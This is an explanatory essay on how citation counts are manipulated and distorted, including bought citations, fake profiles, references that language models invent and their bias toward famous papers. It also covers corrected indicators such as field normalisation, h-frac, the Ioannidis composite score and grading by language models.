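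They then collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles and picked out 1,016 authors whose citations had risen at least tenfold in one year. They compared five of the most suspicious with authors of similar field, age and citation total. In their peak year, the suspicious authors had 96% fewer citations on Scopus than on Google Scholar, while the matched authors had 43% fewer. One scientist gained 2,025 citations in a year because 45 papers each cited 45 of their works. Some citing papers had very little text, including one with three double-spaced pages and more than 200 references, 167 of them to the same author.

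To see how Google Scholar would treat an obvious fake, Ibrahim and colleagues invented a researcher at a fictional university and had ChatGPT write 20 articles on fake news under that name. They uploaded the articles to ResearchGate, which accepted them instantly, and to the preprint servers Authorea and OSF, which took two days. They couldn't register on arXiv without an address at a credible institution or another user's endorsement, but arXiv was one of the servers that supplied many of the citations to authors with irregular profiles.

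The invented researcher soon had 380 citations, an h-index of 19 and 36th place among the most-cited people in the "Fake News" research area. Twenty papers that each cite the other 19 would produce exactly this citation count (20 × 19 = 380) and h-index. Some of the cited papers existed only as entries in the fake reference lists. *The Google Scholar Experiment* (Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas, 2013) had already raised citation counts with false papers.

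Authorea deleted the articles two weeks after making them public, but their citations stayed on Google Scholar. Those citations might have disappeared eventually, but 32% of the articles that cited the five suspicious authors were no longer on their original servers, and the citations from them still counted.

Finally, Ibrahim and colleagues bought 50 citations for their invented researcher from a company that advertised a citation booster. According to a summary by CEF-CFR, a Canadian website, the price was $300, or $6 a citation, and the delivery time was 33 to 40 days. The citations came from five papers. Four of them discussed the politics of fake news but appeared in the same special issue of a chemistry journal. The publishers' association ALPSP reports in *Citation manipulation is on the rise* that paper mills now sell packages of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations. It suggests that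 free AI writing tools may be pushing the mills into this business, because fewer customers need to buy a paper.

A bought citation looks like any other in a database, so Ibrahim and colleagues propose a measure of how many of a researcher's citations come in bulk from the same papers. Their c²-index is the largest number n such that n papers each cite the researcher at least n times. Some Nobel laureates score above 40, because people cite many of their papers together. To correct for this, Ibrahim and colleagues multiply the index by the share of the researcher's citations that come from those n papers. No laureate then scores above 2, while 485 other scientists score at least 5. They treat a high score as only a warning sign, since a pioneer in a small field might also have one.

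Proving that an article is fake doesn't show who made it. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes fake articles on preprint servers that seemed designed to raise certain researchers' citation counts. One 2025 conference submission had 91 citations when the investigators checked it. The researchers who gained most denied any involvement and said they had reported the articles to publishers themselves.

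### References to papers that don't exist

AI writing tools have added a kind of false citation that may benefit nobody. A language model that writes references from memory can cite a paper that doesn't exist, with a plausible title, real researchers' names and a well-known conference. Such a reference raises a citation count only if a database credits it to someone. OpenAlex drops these references, but Google Scholar can create an entry for a paper that appears only in other papers' reference lists.

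*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight leading AI and computer security venues. Software flagged 2,530 references, which 16 people then checked by hand over about a month. They confirmed that 739 references, in 604 papers, were invalid. Some of these papers predate ChatGPT, so careless authors and garbled records account for part of the total.

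Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found a steeper rise at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. Their totals are minimums because they checked by hand only references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences and had no match in the databases. For NeurIPS 2025, *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports 100 invented references in 53 of the 5,290 accepted papers. Those figures come from GPTZero, which sells detection software and so has an interest in finding many. In biomedicine, a team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million papers, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

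| Papers | Period | Share with an invented or untraceable reference |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 2024 | 0.28% (20 papers) |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 2025 | 2.59% (275 papers) |
| Eight AI and security venues | 2020 to 2024 | 0.89% |
| Eight AI and security venues | 2025 | 1.61% |
| NeurIPS | 2025 | 1.0% (53 papers) |
| Biomedical papers in PubMed | 2023 | 0.04% |
| Biomedical papers in PubMed | Early 2026 | 0.36% |

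The rows aren't strictly comparable, because each team had its own test for a false reference. Automatic tools can also miss many false references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) rechecked 50 survey papers on AI and found 13 references that were probably invented, in four of the papers. The first version of the audit extracted no references from three of those four papers, so it missed nine of the 13.

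Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for 111 million references from four large collections of papers. They measured how much the share without a match had risen since language models came into use, rather than judging each reference individually. By August 2025, the increase amounted to 0.39% of references on arXiv. They project 146,932 invented references across the four collections for 2025. Most affected papers had only a few, mixed in with real ones.

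This method gives much higher estimates than Topaz's audit. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reports that Topaz's team found 51 invented references per 10,000 papers in late 2025. Zhao and colleagues' rate for biomedical papers, 0.27% of references, is equivalent to about 1,400 per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team apparently checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which many invented ones would lack. Zhao and colleagues' estimate would include the effect of any other change since 2022 that made references harder to match. The true rate is probably between the two.

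### What conferences and arXiv have done

Reviewers rarely catch invented references. In Xu and colleagues' survey of 97 researchers, 76.7% of reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them. The chairs of ICLR 2026 issued guidelines warning against invented citations. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* notes that reviewers had scored some submissions with invented citations 8 out of 10.

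arXiv has gone further, with its threat of a year's suspension for unchecked AI output. Its moderators already reject a disproportionate number of manuscripts with invented references, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of these references still get through.

Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties. They found a nonexistent ACL paper listed on Google Scholar and cited by several real papers, so an author can copy a false reference without using a language model. They would rather give authors software that checks references before submission. arXiv's stricter rule is easier to defend than they allow, because an author who copies a reference to a nonexistent paper can't have read it. But suspending an author for one false reference out of forty is a heavy penalty.

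Invented references may become less common as models improve. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated a 2023 experiment in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references were fake. In the repeat, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, though some other recent models still did. Such improvements take time to reach published papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 confirmed invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

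### Real papers that models prefer

Accurate references can also distort citation counts if language models keep recommending the same famous papers. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports that when Algaba and colleagues asked models to generate reference lists, the models strongly favoured highly cited papers, recent work, short titles and prestigious venues. In a test described in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Only 40 to 50% of the references existed, and about 90% of the real ones were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field.

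Human authors favour famous papers too. If citation counts follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the inequality that Lu and colleagues measured in computer science implies that the most-cited tenth of papers receives about half of all citations. By this estimate, GPT-4o's references went to famous papers nearly twice as often as human authors' do.

Generated reference lists probably favor famous papers because language models memorize them better. A famous paper appears in thousands of reference lists in a model's training text, so the model can reproduce its details correctly, while it garbles those of an obscure one. An author who deletes the fake references from a generated list is then left mostly with famous papers, even if the model also tried to cite less well-known work. A model that searches a database before answering depends less on memory, though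 the search engine may rank papers by citations.

*Citing Less Critically* (2026) hid real citations in papers, asked models to fill the gaps, and found that the models' bias depended on what the citation was for. The models were also less inclined than human authors to cite people socially close to the author. They also toned down criticism, so a paper that people cite to dispute it may look better regarded than it is.

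Zhao and colleagues looked for the same bias in real reference lists. On arXiv, the researchers named in invented references had 58% more citations than those in comparable real references, counting only names that matched an actual person. Papers with invented references also cited more prominent authors in their real references than matched papers did. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models are redirecting credit on a larger scale than the invented references alone would suggest.

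They call this last result suggestive, and inexperience could also explain it. Newcomers may cite the best-known work because they don't know the rest. On arXiv, senior authors on papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers. The comparison matched papers by date, subject and length of reference list, but not by the authors' experience. A better test would follow the same authors before and after they began using a language model.

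### Who gains from fifty extra citations?

Geoffrey Hinton received nearly 117,000 citations in 2025, so no plausible amount of fraud would change his standing. Fifty bought citations would have raised that count by 0.04%. Even if invented references made up 0.39% of the total, they would account for only about 460 citations.

The models' tendency to cite famous papers could still affect how people read Hinton's citation curve. If models chose a quarter of the references in one paper in ten, and those references went to Hinton twice as often as the ones people choose, his yearly count would rise by 2.5%, or nearly 3,000 citations. That is 0.3% of his total but about two-fifths of the increase in his yearly count in 2025. The models' tendency to cite recent papers would reduce this effect, since his most-cited work is old.

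The same 50 citations can greatly change a junior researcher's record. Someone whose ten papers have 12, 9, 7, 5, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 citations has a total of 39 and an h-index of 4. If five new papers each cite all ten, the total rises to 89 and the h-index to 6. This would cost $300 at the rate Ibrahim and colleagues paid. A committee comparing two applicants by their Google Scholar profiles could easily choose the wrong one, and in a small research area the buyer would also move up the list of most-cited researchers.

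University rankings are vulnerable because a few extreme cases can distort an average. The scientist who gained 2,025 citations in a year would double the average of a department whose 200 papers have ten citations each. The major rankings use Scopus or Web of Science, which would remove most of the effect. If Scopus left out 96% of those citations, as it did on average for the five suspicious authors, the department's average would rise by only 4%. But this wouldn't help if the citations came from journals that Scopus covers.

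## Do corrected indicators remove these faults?

Scopus leaves out many of the suspicious citations that Google Scholar counts, but its counts still aren't comparable across fields. Papers in biomedicine often list more than fifty references and papers in mathematics fewer than twenty, according to *A field- and time-normalized Bayesian approach to measuring the impact* (2024), so a good biomedical paper will usually collect more citations than an equally good mathematical one. Older papers have also had more time to collect citations.

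### Dividing by the field's average

Field normalisation corrects for both differences by comparing a paper with others of the same field and year:

normalised score = the paper's citations / average citations of papers in the same field and year

A field-normalized score divides a paper's citations by the average for its field and year, so a score of 1 is average. If a vision paper has 200 citations and vision papers from its year average 40, it scores 5. If a theory paper has 30 citations and theory papers from its year average 5, it scores 6, slightly higher than the vision paper despite having far fewer citations.

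Normalised scores divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year, so they always average 1 and can't show whether the field is growing. If every deep learning paper from 2020 received twice as many citations, no score would change. Normalising also doesn't correct for differences within a field. A paper that gains 50 citations from a popular account's post, or from a company that sells them, still moves ahead of papers with similar scores.

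### Where does a field end?

The result depends heavily on which papers form the comparison group. The table gives the same two papers three different groups, with invented averages.

| Comparison group | Average citations | Vision paper (200 citations) | Theory paper (30 citations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and theory separately | 40 and 5 | 5 | 6 |
| One field with nine vision papers for every theory paper | 36.5 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
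| A narrow topic within each | 100 and 4 | 2 | 7.5 |

When the papers are grouped in a single field, the theory paper drops from six times the average to below average. An evaluator who used the narrow topics would rate the theory paper nearly four times as high as the vision paper.

The problem is serious in computer science because about half of its papers are now about AI. Suppose AI papers average 20 citations, other computer science papers average 5, and AI makes up 55% of the total. The overall average is then 13.25. A database paper with 10 citations, twice the average outside AI, scores only about 0.75, while an average AI paper scores about 1.5.

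Narrower fields would fix that example, but there is no natural place to stop narrowing. Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*, start with information science, move to the study of citations within it, and then to empirical papers on citations. At each step, someone can argue that the remaining difference in citations is another difference between fields. If each paper becomes its own field, every cited paper scores 1 and the score contains no information. They conclude that choosing the level is a normative decision, which evaluators should fit to their purpose.

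They also measured how much the choice of field classification matters at a large European university. They normalised the citations of its 130 larger research groups twice, once with the roughly 250 subject categories of Web of Science and once with about 4,000 fields that software built from citation links. The two sets of average scores correlated at 0.91, but the scores of 5.4% of the groups changed by more than 0.5, which is half the world average.

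Haunschild, Daniels and Bornmann (2021) compared single papers' field-normalised scores under six field classifications in *Scores of a specific field-normalized indicator calculated with different approaches of field-categorization*. They used 256,743 papers, mostly in chemistry and the life sciences, and sorted them into four classes, from poorly to outstandingly cited. Switching from Web of Science categories to one set of software-built fields moved 18.5% of the papers to a different class. Haunschild and colleagues advise against comparing normalised scores without knowing which classification produced them.

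Machine learning probably fares worse than chemistry, because classifying papers by venue would put every NeurIPS paper in one field, whether on vision, theory or language. Treating each venue as its own field doesn't solve the problem. Waltman and van Eck describe a British analysis in which scores normalised by journal hardly correlated with expert review, while scores normalised by broader field did. If good papers tend to appear in good journals, comparing each paper only with others in its journal removes much of the difference in quality from the scores.

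### Percentiles

An average is a poor summary when a few papers have most of the citations. In AI research, about 20% of papers receive 80% of the citations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024). The top fifth averages four times the overall mean, and the rest average a quarter of it. Most papers score well below 1, and one highly cited paper can raise a whole group's average. Li and colleagues found more than 20,000 citations for the Transformer paper. If the field's average were 40, it would score 500, and a laboratory with that paper and 99 average ones would have a mean score of about 6.

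Evaluators can avoid this by measuring the share of a group's papers that are among the 10% most cited for their field and year. If a tenth of the laboratory's other papers reach the top 10%, adding the Transformer paper raises the share only from 10% to about 11%. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports this share alongside the average score because extreme papers affect the share less.

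A drawback of counting top-10% papers is that the Transformer paper counts no more than one that barely qualifies. Ties are also a problem. For example, in a field of 1,000 papers where 60 have more than 12 citations and 70 have exactly 12, a cut-off of 13 citations puts 6% of papers in the "top 10%", and a cut-off of 12 puts in 13%. One remedy is to count each tied paper as four-sevenths of a top paper, which brings the total to 100.

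Percentiles don't solve the boundary problem. At the European university, changing the classification moved the top-10% share by more than five percentage points for 14.6% of research groups.

### Weighting a citation by the list it comes from

*Normalization at the field level* (2010) divides each citation by the number of references in the citing paper, which avoids classifying fields. A citation from a paper with 50 references counts as 0.02, and one from a paper with 20 counts as 0.05.

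This weighting removes the part of citation inflation that comes from longer reference lists. It also limits one kind of manipulation, since no paper can give more than one citation's worth of credit in total. The three-page paper that cited one author 167 times among more than 200 references would give that author less than 0.84 of a citation. But growth in the number of papers still raises citation totals, and splitting a study into several papers still multiplies the credit it gives.

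Waltman and van Eck (2013), in *A systematic empirical comparison of different approaches for normalizing citation impact indicators*, found that the method did not perform well in practice at making fields comparable. Two other citing-side corrections generally did better than dividing by the field's average.

### Sharing credit among authors

Full counting, which gives every co-author credit for all of a paper's citations, undermines field normalisation. Suppose a field has two papers, one with 9 citations by three universities together and one with 3 citations by a fourth university. Dividing by the field average of 6 gives the papers scores of 1.5 and 0.5. If each university gets full credit, their average score is (1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 1.25, so the average university appears to be above the field average of 1. If the three universities each count a third of their paper, the weighted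 average is 1 again. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (Waltman and van Eck, 2015) therefore recommends fractional counting, especially for comparing countries and organisations.

The same idea can correct the h-index, the largest number h such that a person has h papers with at least h citations each. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) tested a version called h-frac, which divides each paper's citations by its number of authors and then applies the same rule. Four ten-author papers with 40, 30, 20 and 10 citations give a person an h-index of 4, but the divided counts are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the h-frac is 2. Four two-author papers with 12, 10, 8 and 8 citations also give an h-index of 4, but the divided counts are 6, 5, 4 and 4, so the h-frac is also 4.

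Koltun and Hafner ranked 1,000 highly cited researchers in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics by each measure and by number of scientific awards, such as the Turing Award or membership of a national academy. Averaged over the four fields and two databases, the rank correlation between the h-index and awards fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. For h-frac, it was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019. H-frac also predicted awards five years ahead better than the h-index did.

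The h-index did worst in physics, where its correlation with awards on Scopus fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019. The highly cited physicists came to average 952 co-authors per paper, because collaborations at particle accelerators list every member on every paper. But the average decline remained when Koltun and Hafner removed researchers with more than 100 co-authors per paper, so these collaborations are only an extreme case of a wider change in authorship.

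We can also convert a reported statistic into the chance that, of two researchers with different numbers of awards, the one with more awards has the higher score. A score unrelated to awards would give 50%.

| Measure in 2019 | Computer science, Scopus | Computer science, Google Scholar | Physics, Scopus | Physics, Google Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total citations | 66% | 69% | 54% | 46% |
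| Citations per paper | 55% | 55% | 67% | 49% |
| h-index | 69% | 74% | 51% | 42% |
| h-frac | 71% | 76% | 85% | 73% |

H-frac improves greatly on the h-index in physics but by only two percentage points in computer science, the field most relevant to deep learning. The h-index was still a fair guide in computer science in 2019. Some papers about large models have since had much longer author lists, so the gap between the two indicators may have widened.

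Awards are an imperfect measure, because committees may look at citations and many of the awards in the study are American. Koltun and Hafner didn't adjust for self-citations, differences between fields or the order of authors. Dividing citations equally among coauthors can also be unfair, since a first author who did most of the work gets the same credit as someone who ran one experiment.

### Six counts in one score

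The best-known ranking of individual scientists does take the order of authors into account. Stanford's John Ioannidis and colleagues publish it with Elsevier's data, and universities often announce how many of their staff are on what they call the list of the world's top 2% of scientists. Its composite score adds up six counts, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

c = sum of ln(count + 1) / ln(highest count of any scientist + 1)

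The table lists the six counts and the score for each of two invented researchers. The score is calculated using the highest values that Ioannidis, Baas and colleagues (2019) give in *A standardized citation metrics author database annotated for scientific field*. The hm-index is a version of the h-index that counts a paper with four authors as a quarter of a paper.

| Count | Member of large teams | Lead author |
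|---|---|---|
| All citations | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| h-index | 40 | 20 |
| hm-index | 12 | 12 |
| Citations to papers as only author | 0 | 200 |
| Citations to papers as only or first author | 100 | 1,000 |
| Citations to papers as only, first or last author | 500 | 1,500 |
| Composite score | 2.88 | 3.36 |

The lead author scores higher despite having a fifth as many citations. In computing, authors with at least five papers needed a score of 2.38 to be in the top tenth, so both would rank high.

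*Multiple Citation Indicators and Their Composite across Scientific Disciplines* (Ioannidis, Klavans and Boyack, 2016) first tested the composite score by looking for the 47 Nobel laureates of 2011 to 2015 among the 14,150 highest-ranked scientists. That score placed 31 of them in this group, compared with 26 for the hm-index, 18 for the h-index and 15 for total citations. This is good evidence that adjusting for authorship helps. However, the test used citations from 2013, after some of the laureates had won, and a prize attracts citations. Youyou Tu and William Campbell, whose work led to important drugs against parasites, did not rank near the top on any of the six counts.

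The formula suits deep learning poorly because it gives so much weight to single-author papers, which are rare in the field. If a researcher who works in large teams wrote one paper alone and it received ten citations, their composite score would rise by about 0.2. To get the same gain from the total-citations term, their total citations would have to grow more than twelvefold. Two equally influential people could rank far apart on the list because one of them wrote a short solo paper.

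The current edition dates from 7 October 2026 and covers citations up to the end of 2025. *August 2026 data-update for "Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators"* (Ioannidis, 2026) includes the top 100,000 scientists by composite score and anyone in the top 2% of one of 174 subfields. It gives separate results for whole careers and for 2025 alone, with and without self-citations, and flags citations to and from retracted papers.

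These extra columns help expose manipulation. In the 2019 version, 1,085 of the top 100,000 authors had received more than 40% of their career citations from themselves or their co-authors. Another column divides a scientist's citations by the number of papers citing them, which would identify people who receive many citations from each paper. But the data come from Scopus, which doesn't index arXiv, so the ranking misses citations from preprints.

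*Frequently Asked Questions*, a document published with the data, explains that some listed scientists may not be excellent and that absence from the list doesn't mean someone's work is poor. The team that compiles the list does not issue certificates. A university that presents the list as proof of excellence therefore claims more than the team does.

### Counting only influential citations

All the indicators discussed so far count a passing mention the same as a citation from someone who built on the work. Semantic Scholar's label for highly influential citations addresses this, and Valenzuela and colleagues showed that software can find most important citations. But unimportant citations are so common that even a small error rate produces many false positives.

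Based on the test's error rates, the software wrongly flags about 8% of unimportant citations. Suppose a survey has 1,000 citations, 20 of them important, and a method paper has 200, 40 of them important. The software would flag about 100 citations of the survey and about 50 of the method paper. The method paper has twice as many important citations but would appear to have half as many. This assumes the same error rate for both papers, and newer software may do better.

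Counting only influential citations doesn't remove the preference for recent work either. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) found that influential citations in the AI subfields it examined had shifted towards newer papers, as other citations had. The labels also don't measure the quality of the cited paper, because a flawed paper can be important to many other papers.

### Asking a language model for a grade

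Language models can score a paper's quality on the day it appears, without using citations. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, grade 96,800 articles submitted to the UK's 2021 research assessment. They gave it the titles and abstracts and the four-point scale that the expert panels used.

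A single answer is crude because it must be a whole number. Averaging several answers helps, and Thelwall and Yang tried to get the same benefit with less computation by using the probability the model assigned to each possible grade. If it assigns 60% to 3* and 40% to 4*, the score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. This slightly improved agreement with expert grades. Prompting the model to write the percentages in its answer made agreement substantially worse.

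The organisers had destroyed the grades of individual articles, so the study compared each score with the average grade of the department that submitted the article. According to Thelwall and Yang, earlier work found that in most fields, scores from the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini agree with these averages better than long-term citation rates do. Scores from Google's Gemini also agreed with the averages, but less well.

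Even a good scorer has a low correlation with departmental averages. If a tenth of the variation in grades is between departments, a perfect scorer would have a correlation of only about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1) with the averages. A correlation of 0.2 would then imply about 0.63 with the grades of individual articles. This conversion works only if the scorer's mistakes are unrelated to the department. A model might favour topics or a writing style common in famous departments, which would raise the correlation without making the model better at judging individual articles.

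A model that reads only the abstract also can't check whether the data support the claims, so its score mostly reflects how good the work sounds. If committees used such scores, authors would have a reason to write abstracts that score well, which would cost less than buying citations.

### What the declarations ask of evaluators

Three international statements set out how evaluators should use indicators, and they differ in what they forbid. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which a group of editors and publishers drafted in 2012, mainly targets the journal impact factor. Under DORA, funders and universities should not use journal-based measures to judge the quality of individual articles or to decide hiring, promotion and funding. They should judge the content of the work and give credit for outputs such as datasets and software. A committee that compares two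 applicants by their citation totals doesn't break DORA's central rule.

That committee's approach conflicts with the Leiden Manifesto, which five specialists in research metrics published in *Nature* in 2015. Its ten principles include using numbers to support expert judgement rather than replace it, allowing for differences between fields, letting researchers check the data about them, and judging individuals by reading their work. It also warns against false precision, such as ranking people by small differences in a score. The manifesto's support for field normalisation comes partly from Ludo Waltman, one of the five, who has helped to develop the method.

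The 2022 agreement behind the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) goes furthest. Organisations that sign it commit to basing assessment mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review at the centre, and to abandoning inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index. Each institution has considerable discretion over which uses count as inappropriate. Signatories also agree not to use university rankings to assess researchers.

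Research assessment often falls short of these commitments. In a 2024 survey of 3,827 researchers that Thelwall and Yang cite, 55% said evaluators judged their work entirely or mostly by indicators, and 2% said assessment was purely qualitative.

### Is expert judgement any better?

Giving expert judgment priority over indicators helps only if experts judge well, and their record is mixed. Two NeurIPS committees each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Experts can also be biased. In 1997, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold reported that women applying for Swedish medical fellowships had to be about 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same competence score. Expert review on a national scale is expensive as well.

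They could show this only because they had publication and citation data to compare with the reviewers' scores. *Gender Bias Impacts Top-Merited Candidates* similarly gives each applicant a seven-part score that includes citations, the h-index and the share of papers as first or last author. Two of the seven parts depend on journal prestige, the kind of measure that DORA warns against, so the score has faults too. But a university without any such data would find it much harder to notice that its panels were unfair.

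*Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2022), a review for the UK's higher education funders, recommended warning assessors about bias in citation data. It also recommended recording how often assessors agree before they discuss their grades, to show how good an automatic score has to be to match them.

Combining reviews with citation counts can predict quality better than either alone if their errors differ. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.4 with quality, and their errors are unrelated. Their average then has a correlation of about 0.53 with quality, and the chance of picking the better of two papers rises from 63% to 68%. If shared biases, such as a preference for famous authors, raise the correlation between reviews and citations to 0.5, the average has a correlation of only 0.46 with quality, and the chance is 65%. A committee can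 get closer to the larger gain by having its reviewers read and grade the work before they see any citation counts.
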